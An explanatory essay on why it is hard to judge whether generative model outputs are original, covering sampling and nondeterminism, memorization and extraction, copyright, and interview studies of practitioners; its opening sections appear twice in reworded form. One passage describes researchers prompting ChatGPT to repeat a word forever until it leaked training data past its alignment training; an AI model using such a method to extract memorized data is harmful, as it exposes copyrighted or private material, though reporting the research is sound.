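# Why it is hard to predict whether a generative model's output is original, and what interpretability can say about where it comes from

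## How generative models produce outputs, and what "original" can mean

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, sound or code after training on a large body of examples. ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all run on models of this kind. Much of their output resembles no single training example, but some of it is a near-exact copy of one, such as a photograph or several paragraphs of a newspaper article. The engineers who build these models and the people who use them often cannot predict which kind of output a request will produce, and often cannot tell afterwards which kind they got. This is difficult partly because of how a model produces its output, and partly because "original" has several meanings, so an output can be original in one sense but not in another.

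### Training, tokens and probabilities

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. For a language model, a program runs a passage from the training corpus (the whole body of examples) through the network, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. It repeats this on an enormous scale. Meta's Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025, *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*). Developers then usually add two shorter stages, one that trains the model on instructions paired with correct responses and one that steers it towards answers people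 prefer. After that, the weights stay fixed.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

P(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ₋₁)

After the network produces this distribution, a separate and much simpler procedure picks one token from it, adds the token to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that supplies much of the vocabulary below, illustrates this step with the prompt "once upon a". A model trained on many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95%. The other 5% is split among the other tokens, including "midnight", because the training data may also contain Poe's "The Raven", which opens "Once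 upon a midnight dreary".

Sampling means choosing the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that "midnight" gets the whole 5%. About nineteen of twenty runs of the same prompt will start a fairy tale, and one will start something closer to Poe. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, the texts may have nothing in common from that point on.

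A setting called temperature controls how strongly the procedure favors the most likely token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 2, the split between "time" and "midnight" becomes roughly 81 to 19, and at 0.5 it becomes 99.7 to 0.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and engineers call this limiting case greedy decoding.

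The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small uncertainties at each step compound quickly. If each token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 95%, the model has only about a 0.6% chance of producing that exact passage. Any claim about what a model will output is therefore a claim about frequencies. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a system that might reproduce a piece of its training data 10% of the time for one prompt and 73% of the time for another. A single run without a copy is weak evidence that the next run won't produce one.

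Most image generators are instead diffusion models, which start from an image of random noise and remove the noise step by step, guided by the user's text prompt, until a coherent picture remains. Most of the randomness comes from the starting noise. Given the prompt "cat in a red and white striped hat", different starting noise produces different cats in different hats, all of which fit the prompt. For certain prompts, though, the model reproduces a picture from its training data.

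### Why the same settings can give different outputs

A computer derives the "random" choices used in sampling from a starting number, the seed, by a fixed calculation, so the same seed yields the same choices. Greedy decoding needs no random choices. In theory, then, an engineer who fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero should get the same text every time. Pizard and colleagues describe greedy decoding as deterministic in this sense.

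Deployed systems do not behave that way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this. They gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

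The cause begins with rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. A small number can be lost to rounding when it is added to a much larger one. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When He and colleagues summed the same eight numbers in shuffled orders, they found 102 different totals.

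That explains why results can differ, but not why they differ between runs, since a program that always adds in the same order always rounds the same way. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model generates text, the variation comes mainly from how many other people are using the service. A server handles requests in batches and, for speed, arranges its additions differently for large batches and small ones. Batch size depends on traffic, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors inside graphics chips for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this hardly matters for text generation. The rounding differences are usually far too small to affect the output, but when two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding error can decide between them, and everything after that token may change.

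He and colleagues then rewrote the calculations so that each request goes through the same additions whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 completions were identical, but the new calculations were slower. On a smaller model, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one user's request for repeatable output made the server run a whole batch with the slower method, which cut its throughput by 56%.

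Commercial services promise only limited reproducibility. Anthropic warns in its developer reference page, *Method*, that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. Cohere's *predictable outputs* page describes a seed that makes the model return the same tokens for the same request, though updates to the model behind the service may invalidate it. It is less clear how often outputs diverge in practice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds produced divergences at only a few token positions, which fits the Feynman result, where outputs agreed for a long stretch before diverging. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics chips can alter responses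 significantly, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can spread through everything that follows.

Fixing the seed does not remove this variation. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a fixed seed controls the randomness in sampling, but only batch-independent calculation removes the numerical variation. The numerical variation also persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, which then affects sampling. None of these experiments looked for copied text, but anyone who reruns a prompt to check a suspicious passage may get a different answer with every setting unchanged. The rerun can't show whether the passage in the first output was copied.

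### Four questions in "is it original?"

Suppose the output is fixed and in front of us. Someone who asks whether it is original may want to know any of four things:

- Does it repeat a stretch of the training corpus word for word?
- Is it a close variant of something in the training corpus?
- Is it new to the world, whatever the model trained on?
- Does the law count it as an original work, or as an infringement of somebody else's?

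The answers can conflict even in a small case. A model whose training corpus ends in 2023 might write a ten-line function identical to one that a programmer first published in 2025. The model cannot have copied it, and if the corpus contained nothing like it, the function is not a variant of training text either. Yet it is not new to the world. In US law the match alone would not be infringement, because infringement requires copying. The user might still have no copyright in the function, because under US Copyright Office guidance quoted by Cooper and Grimmelmann, copyright "does not extend to purely AI-generated material".

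Even verbatim copying has to be defined by convention, because every English text shares short phrases with millions of others. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the research field's standard as a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. The conversion varies with the text, and Cooper and Grimmelmann cite another study in which 50 tokens averaged only 25 words. A match this long is unlikely to occur by chance, again because the probabilities multiply. If each token of a passage were as uncertain as a coin toss, the chance of matching 50 in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵. But a model could easily produce a five-word phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having been trained on the book in which it also occurs. Cooper wrote the essay to object to a study that counted such short matches as evidence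 of copying.

A strict test for exact copies misses outputs that any reader would call copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a case from earlier research in which a model received the start of an encyclopedia-style entry on a sea snail, *Conus patae*. The model continued with two sentences, totaling 30 words, that match the training text exactly, and then wrote the heading "Description" where the original has "Distribution". This did not count as extraction under the rule that the next 50 tokens must all match. The problem is worse with images because a model almost never reproduces a picture pixel for pixel. When researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a slightly shifted, grainier version of a photograph of her from the training data. They counted two images as the same only if the differences between pixels were very small. This rule misses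 many looser copies, but the ones it catches are hard to dispute.

It is harder still to tell whether something is new to the world, because nobody has a catalogue of everything people have made. A search can find an earlier example, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Having the entire training corpus would not help much, since the earlier work may lie outside it.

Copyright law uses different criteria, and the length of a passage is a poor guide to whether copying it infringes. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast two American decisions: one court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable. A model may reproduce pages of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which they class as public domain, without infringing copyright. They also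 show pictures that ChatGPT's image generator made of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The pictures look new, and they are not near-exact copies of any training image, since there was no such scene to copy. They could still raise a copyright problem because the character is recognizable.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Three terms apply when a model or its output contains a copy of training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs such a copy, whether or not anyone wanted it. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately obtains the copy.

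Memorization is a property of the weights, which training creates, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody runs the model. The paper compares this to Google Books. Google stores complete scans but permanently blocks one snippet on each page and one page in ten from display, so the blocked text is memorized but never regurgitated. A company can likewise filter a model's outputs to stop copies from reaching users without changing the weights. Whether such weights are legally a copy is a separate dispute.

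Some defenders of AI companies have argued that the copying happens only in the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that, with exact enough instructions for measuring and translating, one could find a *Times* article in the dimensions of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann grant that a prompt can contain the text. They give the example of a trivial model that returns whatever the user types, which can "generate" anything but has memorized nothing. They also asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and then a parody they had just written, about spices and a diner. It repeated both equally well, so repeating the monologue was no evidence of memorization. The *Times*'s examples were different because ChatGPT continued the articles with hundreds of words that the prompts did not contain and that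 chance cannot plausibly explain.

I find no good answer to this on the toothpick side, but it means that anyone who claims extraction must show that the match is long and that the prompt did not leak it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tries to turn these requirements into a formal test, partly because courts now hear such claims as expert evidence.

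## How generative models produce outputs, and what "original" can mean

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, sound or code after training on a large body of examples. ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all run on generative models. Much of what these models produce resembles no single training example, but some of it is a near-exact copy of one, such as a photograph or several paragraphs of a newspaper article. Developers and users often cannot predict which kind of output a request will produce, and often cannot determine afterwards which kind they got. This is difficult partly because of how models produce outputs, and partly because "original" has several meanings, so an output can be original in one sense but not in another.

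### Training, tokens and probabilities

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets these weights. For a language model, a program runs a passage from the training corpus (the whole body of examples) through the network, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. It repeats this on an enormous scale. Meta's Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025, *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*). Developers then usually add two shorter stages, one on instructions paired with correct responses and one that steers the model towards answers people prefer. After that the weights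 stay fixed.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. From a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

P(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A separate, much simpler procedure then picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor that supplies much of the terminology below, illustrates this step with the prompt "once upon a". A model trained on many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95%. The other 5% is split among the remaining tokens, and "midnight" gets some of it because the corpus may also contain Poe's "The Raven", which opens "Once upon a midnight dreary".

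Sampling means choosing the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose "midnight" gets the whole 5%. Out of twenty runs of the same prompt, about nineteen will start a fairy tale and one will start something closer to Poe. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, the texts may have nothing in common from that point on.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours the most likely token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 2, the split between "time" and "midnight" becomes roughly 81 to 19, and at 0.5 it becomes 99.7 to 0.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and this limiting case is called greedy decoding.

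The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small uncertainties at each step compound quickly. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has only about a 0.6% chance of being generated exactly. Any claim about what a model will output is therefore a claim about how often it will do so. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a system that might reproduce a piece of its training data 10% of the time for one prompt and 73% of the time for another. A single run that yields no copy is weak evidence about what the next run will yield.

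Most image generators are instead diffusion models, which start from an image of random noise and remove the noise step by step, guided by the user's text prompt, until a coherent picture remains. Changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices, changes the starting noise. With the prompt "cat in a red and white striped hat", two different seeds produce different cats in different hats, and both pictures fit the prompt. For some prompts, though, the process produces a near-copy of a picture from the training data.

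### Why the same settings can give different outputs

A computer calculates the "random" choices in sampling from a seed, using a fixed procedure, so the same seed yields the same choices. Greedy decoding needs no random choices. In principle, then, an engineer who fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero should get the same text every time. Pizard and colleagues describe greedy decoding as deterministic in this sense.

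Deployed systems often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

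Rounding is the first part of the cause. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The team added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

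A program that always adds numbers in the same order will always round the same way, so rounding alone does not explain why results change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab traced the changes to how many other people are using the service. A server handles requests in batches, and for speed it arranges its additions differently for large batches and small ones. Batch size depends on traffic, which no single user can see or control. The lab found that another common explanation, the unpredictable order in which parallel processors inside graphics chips finish their work, plays no part when a language model generates text. The differences caused by batch size are usually too small to change the choice of token. But when two candidates have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding error can decide between them, and all the text that follows may change.

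The team then rewrote the calculations so that each request goes through the same additions whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 completions came out identical, but the change made generation slower. On a smaller model, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making outputs repeatable slowed SGLang, a program for running language models, by an average of 34.35%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one user's request for repeatable output forced a whole batch onto the slower method and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

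Commercial services promise only limited repeatability. Anthropic warns in its developer reference page, *Method*, that even at a temperature of 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic". Cohere's *predictable outputs* page offers a seed that makes the model return the same tokens for the same request, but cautions that updates to the model behind the service may invalidate it. Differences may be rare in any one text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found that the differences clustered at a few token positions, which fits the Feynman result, where the outputs agreed for a long stretch before diverging. But according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics chips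 can alter responses significantly, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a rounding difference near the start can spread through everything that follows.

Fixing the seed does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes randomness in sampling, which a seed controls, from numerical variation, which can be eliminated only with calculations that do not vary with the batch. Numerical variation also persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which then affects sampling. The Feynman experiment did not look for copied text, but it is relevant to that search because rerunning a prompt to check a suspicious passage may produce a different text, even with every setting unchanged.

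### Four questions in "is it original?"

Even with one fixed output to examine, someone who asks whether it is original may want to know any of four things:

- Does it repeat a stretch of the training corpus word for word?
- Is it a close variant of something in the training corpus?
- Is it new to the world, whatever the model trained on?
- Does the law count it as an original work, or as an infringement of somebody else's?

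The answers can conflict even in a small case. Suppose a model whose training corpus ends in 2023 writes a ten-line function identical to one that a programmer first wrote and published in 2025. The model cannot have copied it, and if the corpus contained nothing like it, the function is not a variant of training text either. Yet it is not new to the world. Under US law, the match alone would not be infringement, because infringement requires copying. The user might still have no copyright in the function. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the US Copyright Office's guidance that copyright "does not extend to purely AI-generated material".

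Even verbatim copying needs a convention about length, because every English text shares short phrases with many others. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's standard as a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. (The conversion varies with the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite another study in which 50 tokens averaged only 25 words.) If each token of a passage were as uncertain as a coin toss, the chance of matching 50 in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵. Five words are far too few, because a model could easily produce "two cups on the table" without having been trained on a particular book that contains the phrase. Cooper wrote the essay to object to a study that counted matches that short as evidence of copying.

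A strict test for exact copies misses outputs that any reader would call copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a case from earlier research in which a model received the start of an encyclopedia-style entry on a sea snail, *Conus patae*. It continued with two sentences, totaling 30 words, that match the training text exactly, then wrote the heading "Description" where the original has "Distribution". This did not count as a copy under the rule that the next 50 tokens must all match. Exact matching works even less well for images, because a model almost never reproduces a picture pixel for pixel. When researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a slightly shifted, grainier version of a photograph of her from the training data. They counted two images as the same only if the differences between pixels were very small. This rule misses many looser copies,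 but the ones it finds are hard to dispute.

Newness to the world is harder to establish than either, because nobody has a catalogue of everything people have made. A search can find an earlier example but can't rule one out, even if it covers the entire training corpus, since the earlier work may lie outside it.

Copyright law uses different criteria again, and the length of a copied passage is a poor guide to whether it infringes. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast two American decisions. One court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable. A model may reproduce pages of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* without infringing, because the novel is now in the public domain. Cooper and Grimmelmann also discuss pictures that ChatGPT's image generator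 made of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No photograph or film still of that scene existed, so the pictures are not near-exact copies of any training image, but they could still raise a copyright problem because the character is recognizable.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. A model regurgitates the data when it outputs such a copy, whether or not anyone wanted it. Regurgitation counts as extraction when a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy.

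Memorization is thus a property of the weights, which training creates, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody runs the model. Google Books offers a rough comparison. Google's database holds complete scans, but the company permanently blocks one snippet on each page and one page in ten from display, so part of what the database stores never reaches a reader. A company can likewise put filters around a model that stop copies on their way to users without changing what the weights contain. (Whether such weights are themselves a copy in the legal sense is a separate dispute.)

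One objection is that the copied text comes from the prompt rather than the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that, with exact enough instructions for measuring and translating, one could find a *Times* article in the dimensions of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that a prompt can supply the text, since a trivial model that returns whatever the user types can "generate" anything but has memorized nothing. They also asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody about spices and a diner that they had written for the test. It repeated both equally well, so its repetition of the monologue was not evidence of memorization. In the *Times*'s examples, however, ChatGPT continued the articles with long passages that were not in the prompts, and chance cannot plausibly explain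 those passages.

The reply is convincing, but it means that anyone who claims extraction must show that the match is long and that the prompt did not leak the matching text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) formally defines when a match meets these requirements, partly because litigants now cite extraction experiments in court.

AI companies raise a different objection, that their models learn only statistical patterns, as Anthropic said of its Claude models in a court filing. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern can have any degree of detail. One pattern is that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide. Another is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of one Douglas Adams novel. A model that learns enough patterns like the second has memorized the book. There is therefore no sharp line between memorizing and learning in general, which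 is one reason why inspecting the training method alone cannot show which outputs will be copies.

Extracting training data from a model proves that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. OpenAI had claimed that its alignment training kept its models from giving out memorized text. Researchers at Google DeepMind then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output passages of training data, including a biography of the novelist Holly Black. The alignment training had not removed these passages from the model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann know of no method that guarantees that a model has not memorized something it trained on, so the only way to rule out memorization is to prove that the item was never in the training data.

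### Two senses of "black box"

People often explain this uncertainty by calling generative models black boxes, a phrase that covers two separate obstacles. Pizard and colleagues use it for one of them, outsiders' lack of information about the system. The companies behind tools like ChatGPT do not disclose key details of the models or the training data, and they may change a deployed system over time. Users therefore cannot compare an output with the training data or be sure that today's model is the one that produced last month's text. Disclosure would remove this obstacle, and the developers of some open models have published both weights and data.

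The other obstacle, which remains even for someone who can read every weight, is that a model has no index of what it has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast this with a folder of image files, where each file has its own place on the disk, an index records that place, and a standard program can turn any file back into a picture. In a model, a single weight may contribute to many unrelated concepts, and a single memorized picture may depend on a great many weights. They imagine a model that has trained on Disney comics and memorized the first panel of a Scrooge McDuck story. An engineer with full access to that model may have no straightforward way to discover that it has memorized the panel, or to find the prompts that would make it reproduce the panel.

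## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Many people who build products on generative models use them through a company's service and have no access to the weights, so they judge a model by its output. Since 2021, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who work with machine-learning models about how they judge them and where they get stuck. Four of the six studies below deal with model behaviour in general, such as whether an output is correct or has the right tone. The other two bear directly on originality, one among artists who use image generators and one among programmers.

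### Learning what a model does by running it

Engineers had trouble predicting their models' behaviour before ChatGPT existed. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers, recruited in 2021 and 2022, were responsible for models in areas such as autonomous vehicles, advertising and banking. One, at a large cloud-computing company, said the team had no good idea how a model would behave "in production until production", meaning until real customers used it.

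Many of their companies therefore released changes in stages. A new version went to a test system, then to a growing share of customers, and engineers reviewed the results before each step. At a financial-technology company, staff could pose as customers and send a chatbot offensive messages to see whether it swore back. Failures after release became new test cases. At one small company, three people met weekly to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples.

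This method depends on somebody noticing the failure. An engineer whose model predicts clicks on advertisements can check the predictions by counting the clicks later. But an engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn how the models had done, and sometimes never found out. Copying is harder to notice, because a copied paragraph can be accurate, well written and exactly what the user wanted. Unless somebody recognizes the source, nobody records the copying as a failure.

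People who work with language models mostly deal with the uncertainty by reading outputs. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight of them: two doctors, a researcher who studied the models' creative abilities, three founders or technical heads of start-ups that make writing tools, and two artist-researchers who build chatbots. All eight inspected outputs by hand and said that automatic evaluation was not useful for developing their applications. Several had compared a model's benchmark scores with its performance on their own task and found no correlation. Some compared two or three outputs at a time, while one founder printed a thousand, read them all and marked which ones worked.

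The rarer a behaviour is, the more outputs a person needs to read to find it. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, ten of them PhD students. The researchers said that a single output gives a misleading picture of a model, and they often sampled five to ten to "get a feel" for the range. Before she could send requests by program, one researcher had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to bring out rare behaviour.

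An engineer who reads ten outputs will usually notice a common pattern but can easily miss an occasional copy of training text. If a prompt produces a copy in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs include at least one copy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The engineer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If users sent the same prompt a million times, they would receive about 10,000 copies.

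The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed also had no agreed way to measure how much outputs differ, and most relied on an overall impression. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she could not say whether that made the stories similar.

Reading many outputs can expose repetition that a user who asks for one story has no way to notice. When Reif and colleagues had a language model write short biographies of invented historical figures, it called most of the figures Elara. According to research they cite, models asked for a fictional character produce the name "Elara Voss" far more often than one might expect, although it did not appear in public records or published text before 2023. This suggests the name was new when models began to use it. Readers now take it as a sign of machine-written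 text.

Both research teams built displays that help people compare outputs. Reif and colleagues' display merges many texts into a single diagram of branching paths. In tests with crowd workers, the diagram helped people judge which of two sets of outputs was more varied, while a plain list worked better for finding specific differences. Because these displays compare outputs only with one another, they would reveal a recurring name like Elara but not a paragraph that a model copied once from a book.

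### Finding a fault without finding its cause

A team that does notice a problem may still not know what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues spent February to May 2025 interviewing 19 people who build products with language models. They included software engineers, designers, data scientists and researchers, at employers ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most used another company's model rather than training their own.

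Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which is the gap the study's title refers to. A typical product combines the team's prompt, a retrieval step that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, the model, and settings such as temperature. A poor score for the whole product doesn't show which part is responsible. One data scientist said the fault might lie in a combination of six components, so the team had to build a separate set of tests to find it. A designer described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and having no idea why.

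Some teams collected scores without deciding how to act on them. One participant's company measured "groundedness", meaning how well the retrieved documents support an answer. She asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Another participant said it was sometimes easier to start from scratch.

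The interviews were about quality, but teams face the same difficulty when they suspect copying. If a product's answer contains three paragraphs from a published article, the user may have pasted them into the prompt, the retrieval step may have fetched the article, or the model may have memorized it. The remedy depends on the source. A team can change how its product quotes retrieved documents, but it cannot remove an article from the weights of a model it rents.

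This case is easier to investigate than a vague complaint about tone if the team kept records. An engineer can search the saved prompt and retrieved documents for the three paragraphs. Memorization is the likely explanation if they appear in neither, but the output is not evidence of memorization if the search finds them. Without records, the engineer has to run the request again and may get a different answer.

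Twelve of the 19 participants began with what they called "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judged outputs by feel. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet, but conceded that the scores still came down to vibes. Teams at Microsoft also relied on manual testing, which took up 76.6% of the effort in an earlier study that van der Maden and colleagues cite. Van der Maden and colleagues think such methods may be necessary because the systems' outputs vary and their users disagree about what is good, whereas some earlier researchers treated the methods as a stopgap until better metrics arrive.

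Their argument is persuasive for tone. One team thought its chatbot sounded fine until a young Black woman who tested it found it patronizing, and no formula would have settled who was right. Word-for-word copying is different, because a passage either matches a source or does not. A reader can spot a match only if they already know the source, and nobody knows more than a tiny part of a modern training corpus. Searching the corpus would work better than relying on judgement, if the team had a corpus to search.

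### How artists check that an image is new

Some users care about originality for its own sake. In *The Prompt Artists*, Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) studied employees of a large US technology company who made pictures with its text-to-image models. They collected 161 survey responses and interviewed 11 heavy users, several of whom had developed distinctive styles. Irina Blok, a designer, made origami dancers and a cabbage that showed the inside of an orange when sliced. She said she was more satisfied the further an image was from the model's training data.

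The artists had theories about how to get original images. Shai Noy, a software engineer, chose unusual words, such as "intricate" instead of "detailed", because common words often gave uninspiring pictures. Others took vocabulary from architecture blogs or a thesaurus. One artist looked for the model's mistakes and made a style out of them. The model tended to add a face when it drew cats from behind, so he made pictures that used the extra face.

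Chang and colleagues did not test whether these techniques produce images that differ more from the training data, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. According to Noy, a rare word narrows the set of images to those associated with it. That may well move the output away from the average picture, but it could also move it closer to a few particular ones. For example, the very specific prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" led Stable Diffusion to reproduce a photograph of her.

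After making a picture that seemed good, one artist in the study ran it through Google's image search to look for identical or similar images. The artist did this partly because machine-learning models can memorize their training data, and wanted to be sure that the picture was not in it. (The study's introduction attributes the practice to "some" artists, but the interview findings describe only one.) An image search cannot quite establish that, because it covers only pictures that the search engine has indexed, and the training data may include others, such as pictures that have since disappeared from the web.

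The artists also wanted to know whether the idea behind a picture was original, but they had no way to check. An image search might find no other picture of a cabbage with an orange inside, but it would not find a painter's notebook that described the same idea, or a picture that applied it to a melon and a loaf of bread. Chang and colleagues suggest that developers could let users search the training data for the images closest to an output and for parts of the prompt. Either search would help artists check whether the picture is original, but the idea could still have come from somewhere else.

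### How programmers check where code came from

Copying code can have legal consequences for programmers, because much public code carries a licence with conditions such as naming the author. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey sent to 30,659 people who had shown interest in AI coding tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The survey ran for six weeks from 21 January 2024 and produced 574 usable responses from 73 countries. The researchers then interviewed seven of the respondents.

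Two of the seven said they looked for the source of generated code by hand. One had no tool for this, so he searched for the same code on sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. The other pointed out that this works only for public code. If the model had reproduced part of a company's private program, he would probably have no way to find out.

A match between a model's output and existing code does not prove where the output came from. Several respondents said that there are only so many ways to write a given small function, so two programmers, or a programmer and a model, can write the same lines independently. One noted that two developers can easily get very similar or identical code from the same model. Programmers also copy from each other constantly. A snippet may exist in hundreds of projects, and one respondent asked who can be sure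 that the person credited with it wrote it first.

Some developers had reasons not to check generated code for copying. One interviewee recalled that lawyers at a previous job had told him to avoid reading patents related to his work, because a company that knowingly infringes a patent can face higher damages. He could imagine that, for the same reason, it might be safer not to record which lines of code came from a model. Five of the seven interviewees thought legal action over improper use of the tools was unlikely, and one said that the chance of detection was so small that it was "no longer a key concern". Another had considered using a language model to look for copied code, but was uneasy about relying on one model to check another.

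Records were also rare. Among 445 developers whose employers allowed these tools at least in part, 83 (19%) knew of a procedure for documenting their use. Of those 83, 36 said the procedure recorded the prompt, and 27 (about 6% of the 445) said it recorded the whole exchange with the model. Without a record of the whole exchange, somebody who later found a suspicious match might be unable to tell whether the model had supplied the code or the developer had pasted it into the prompt.

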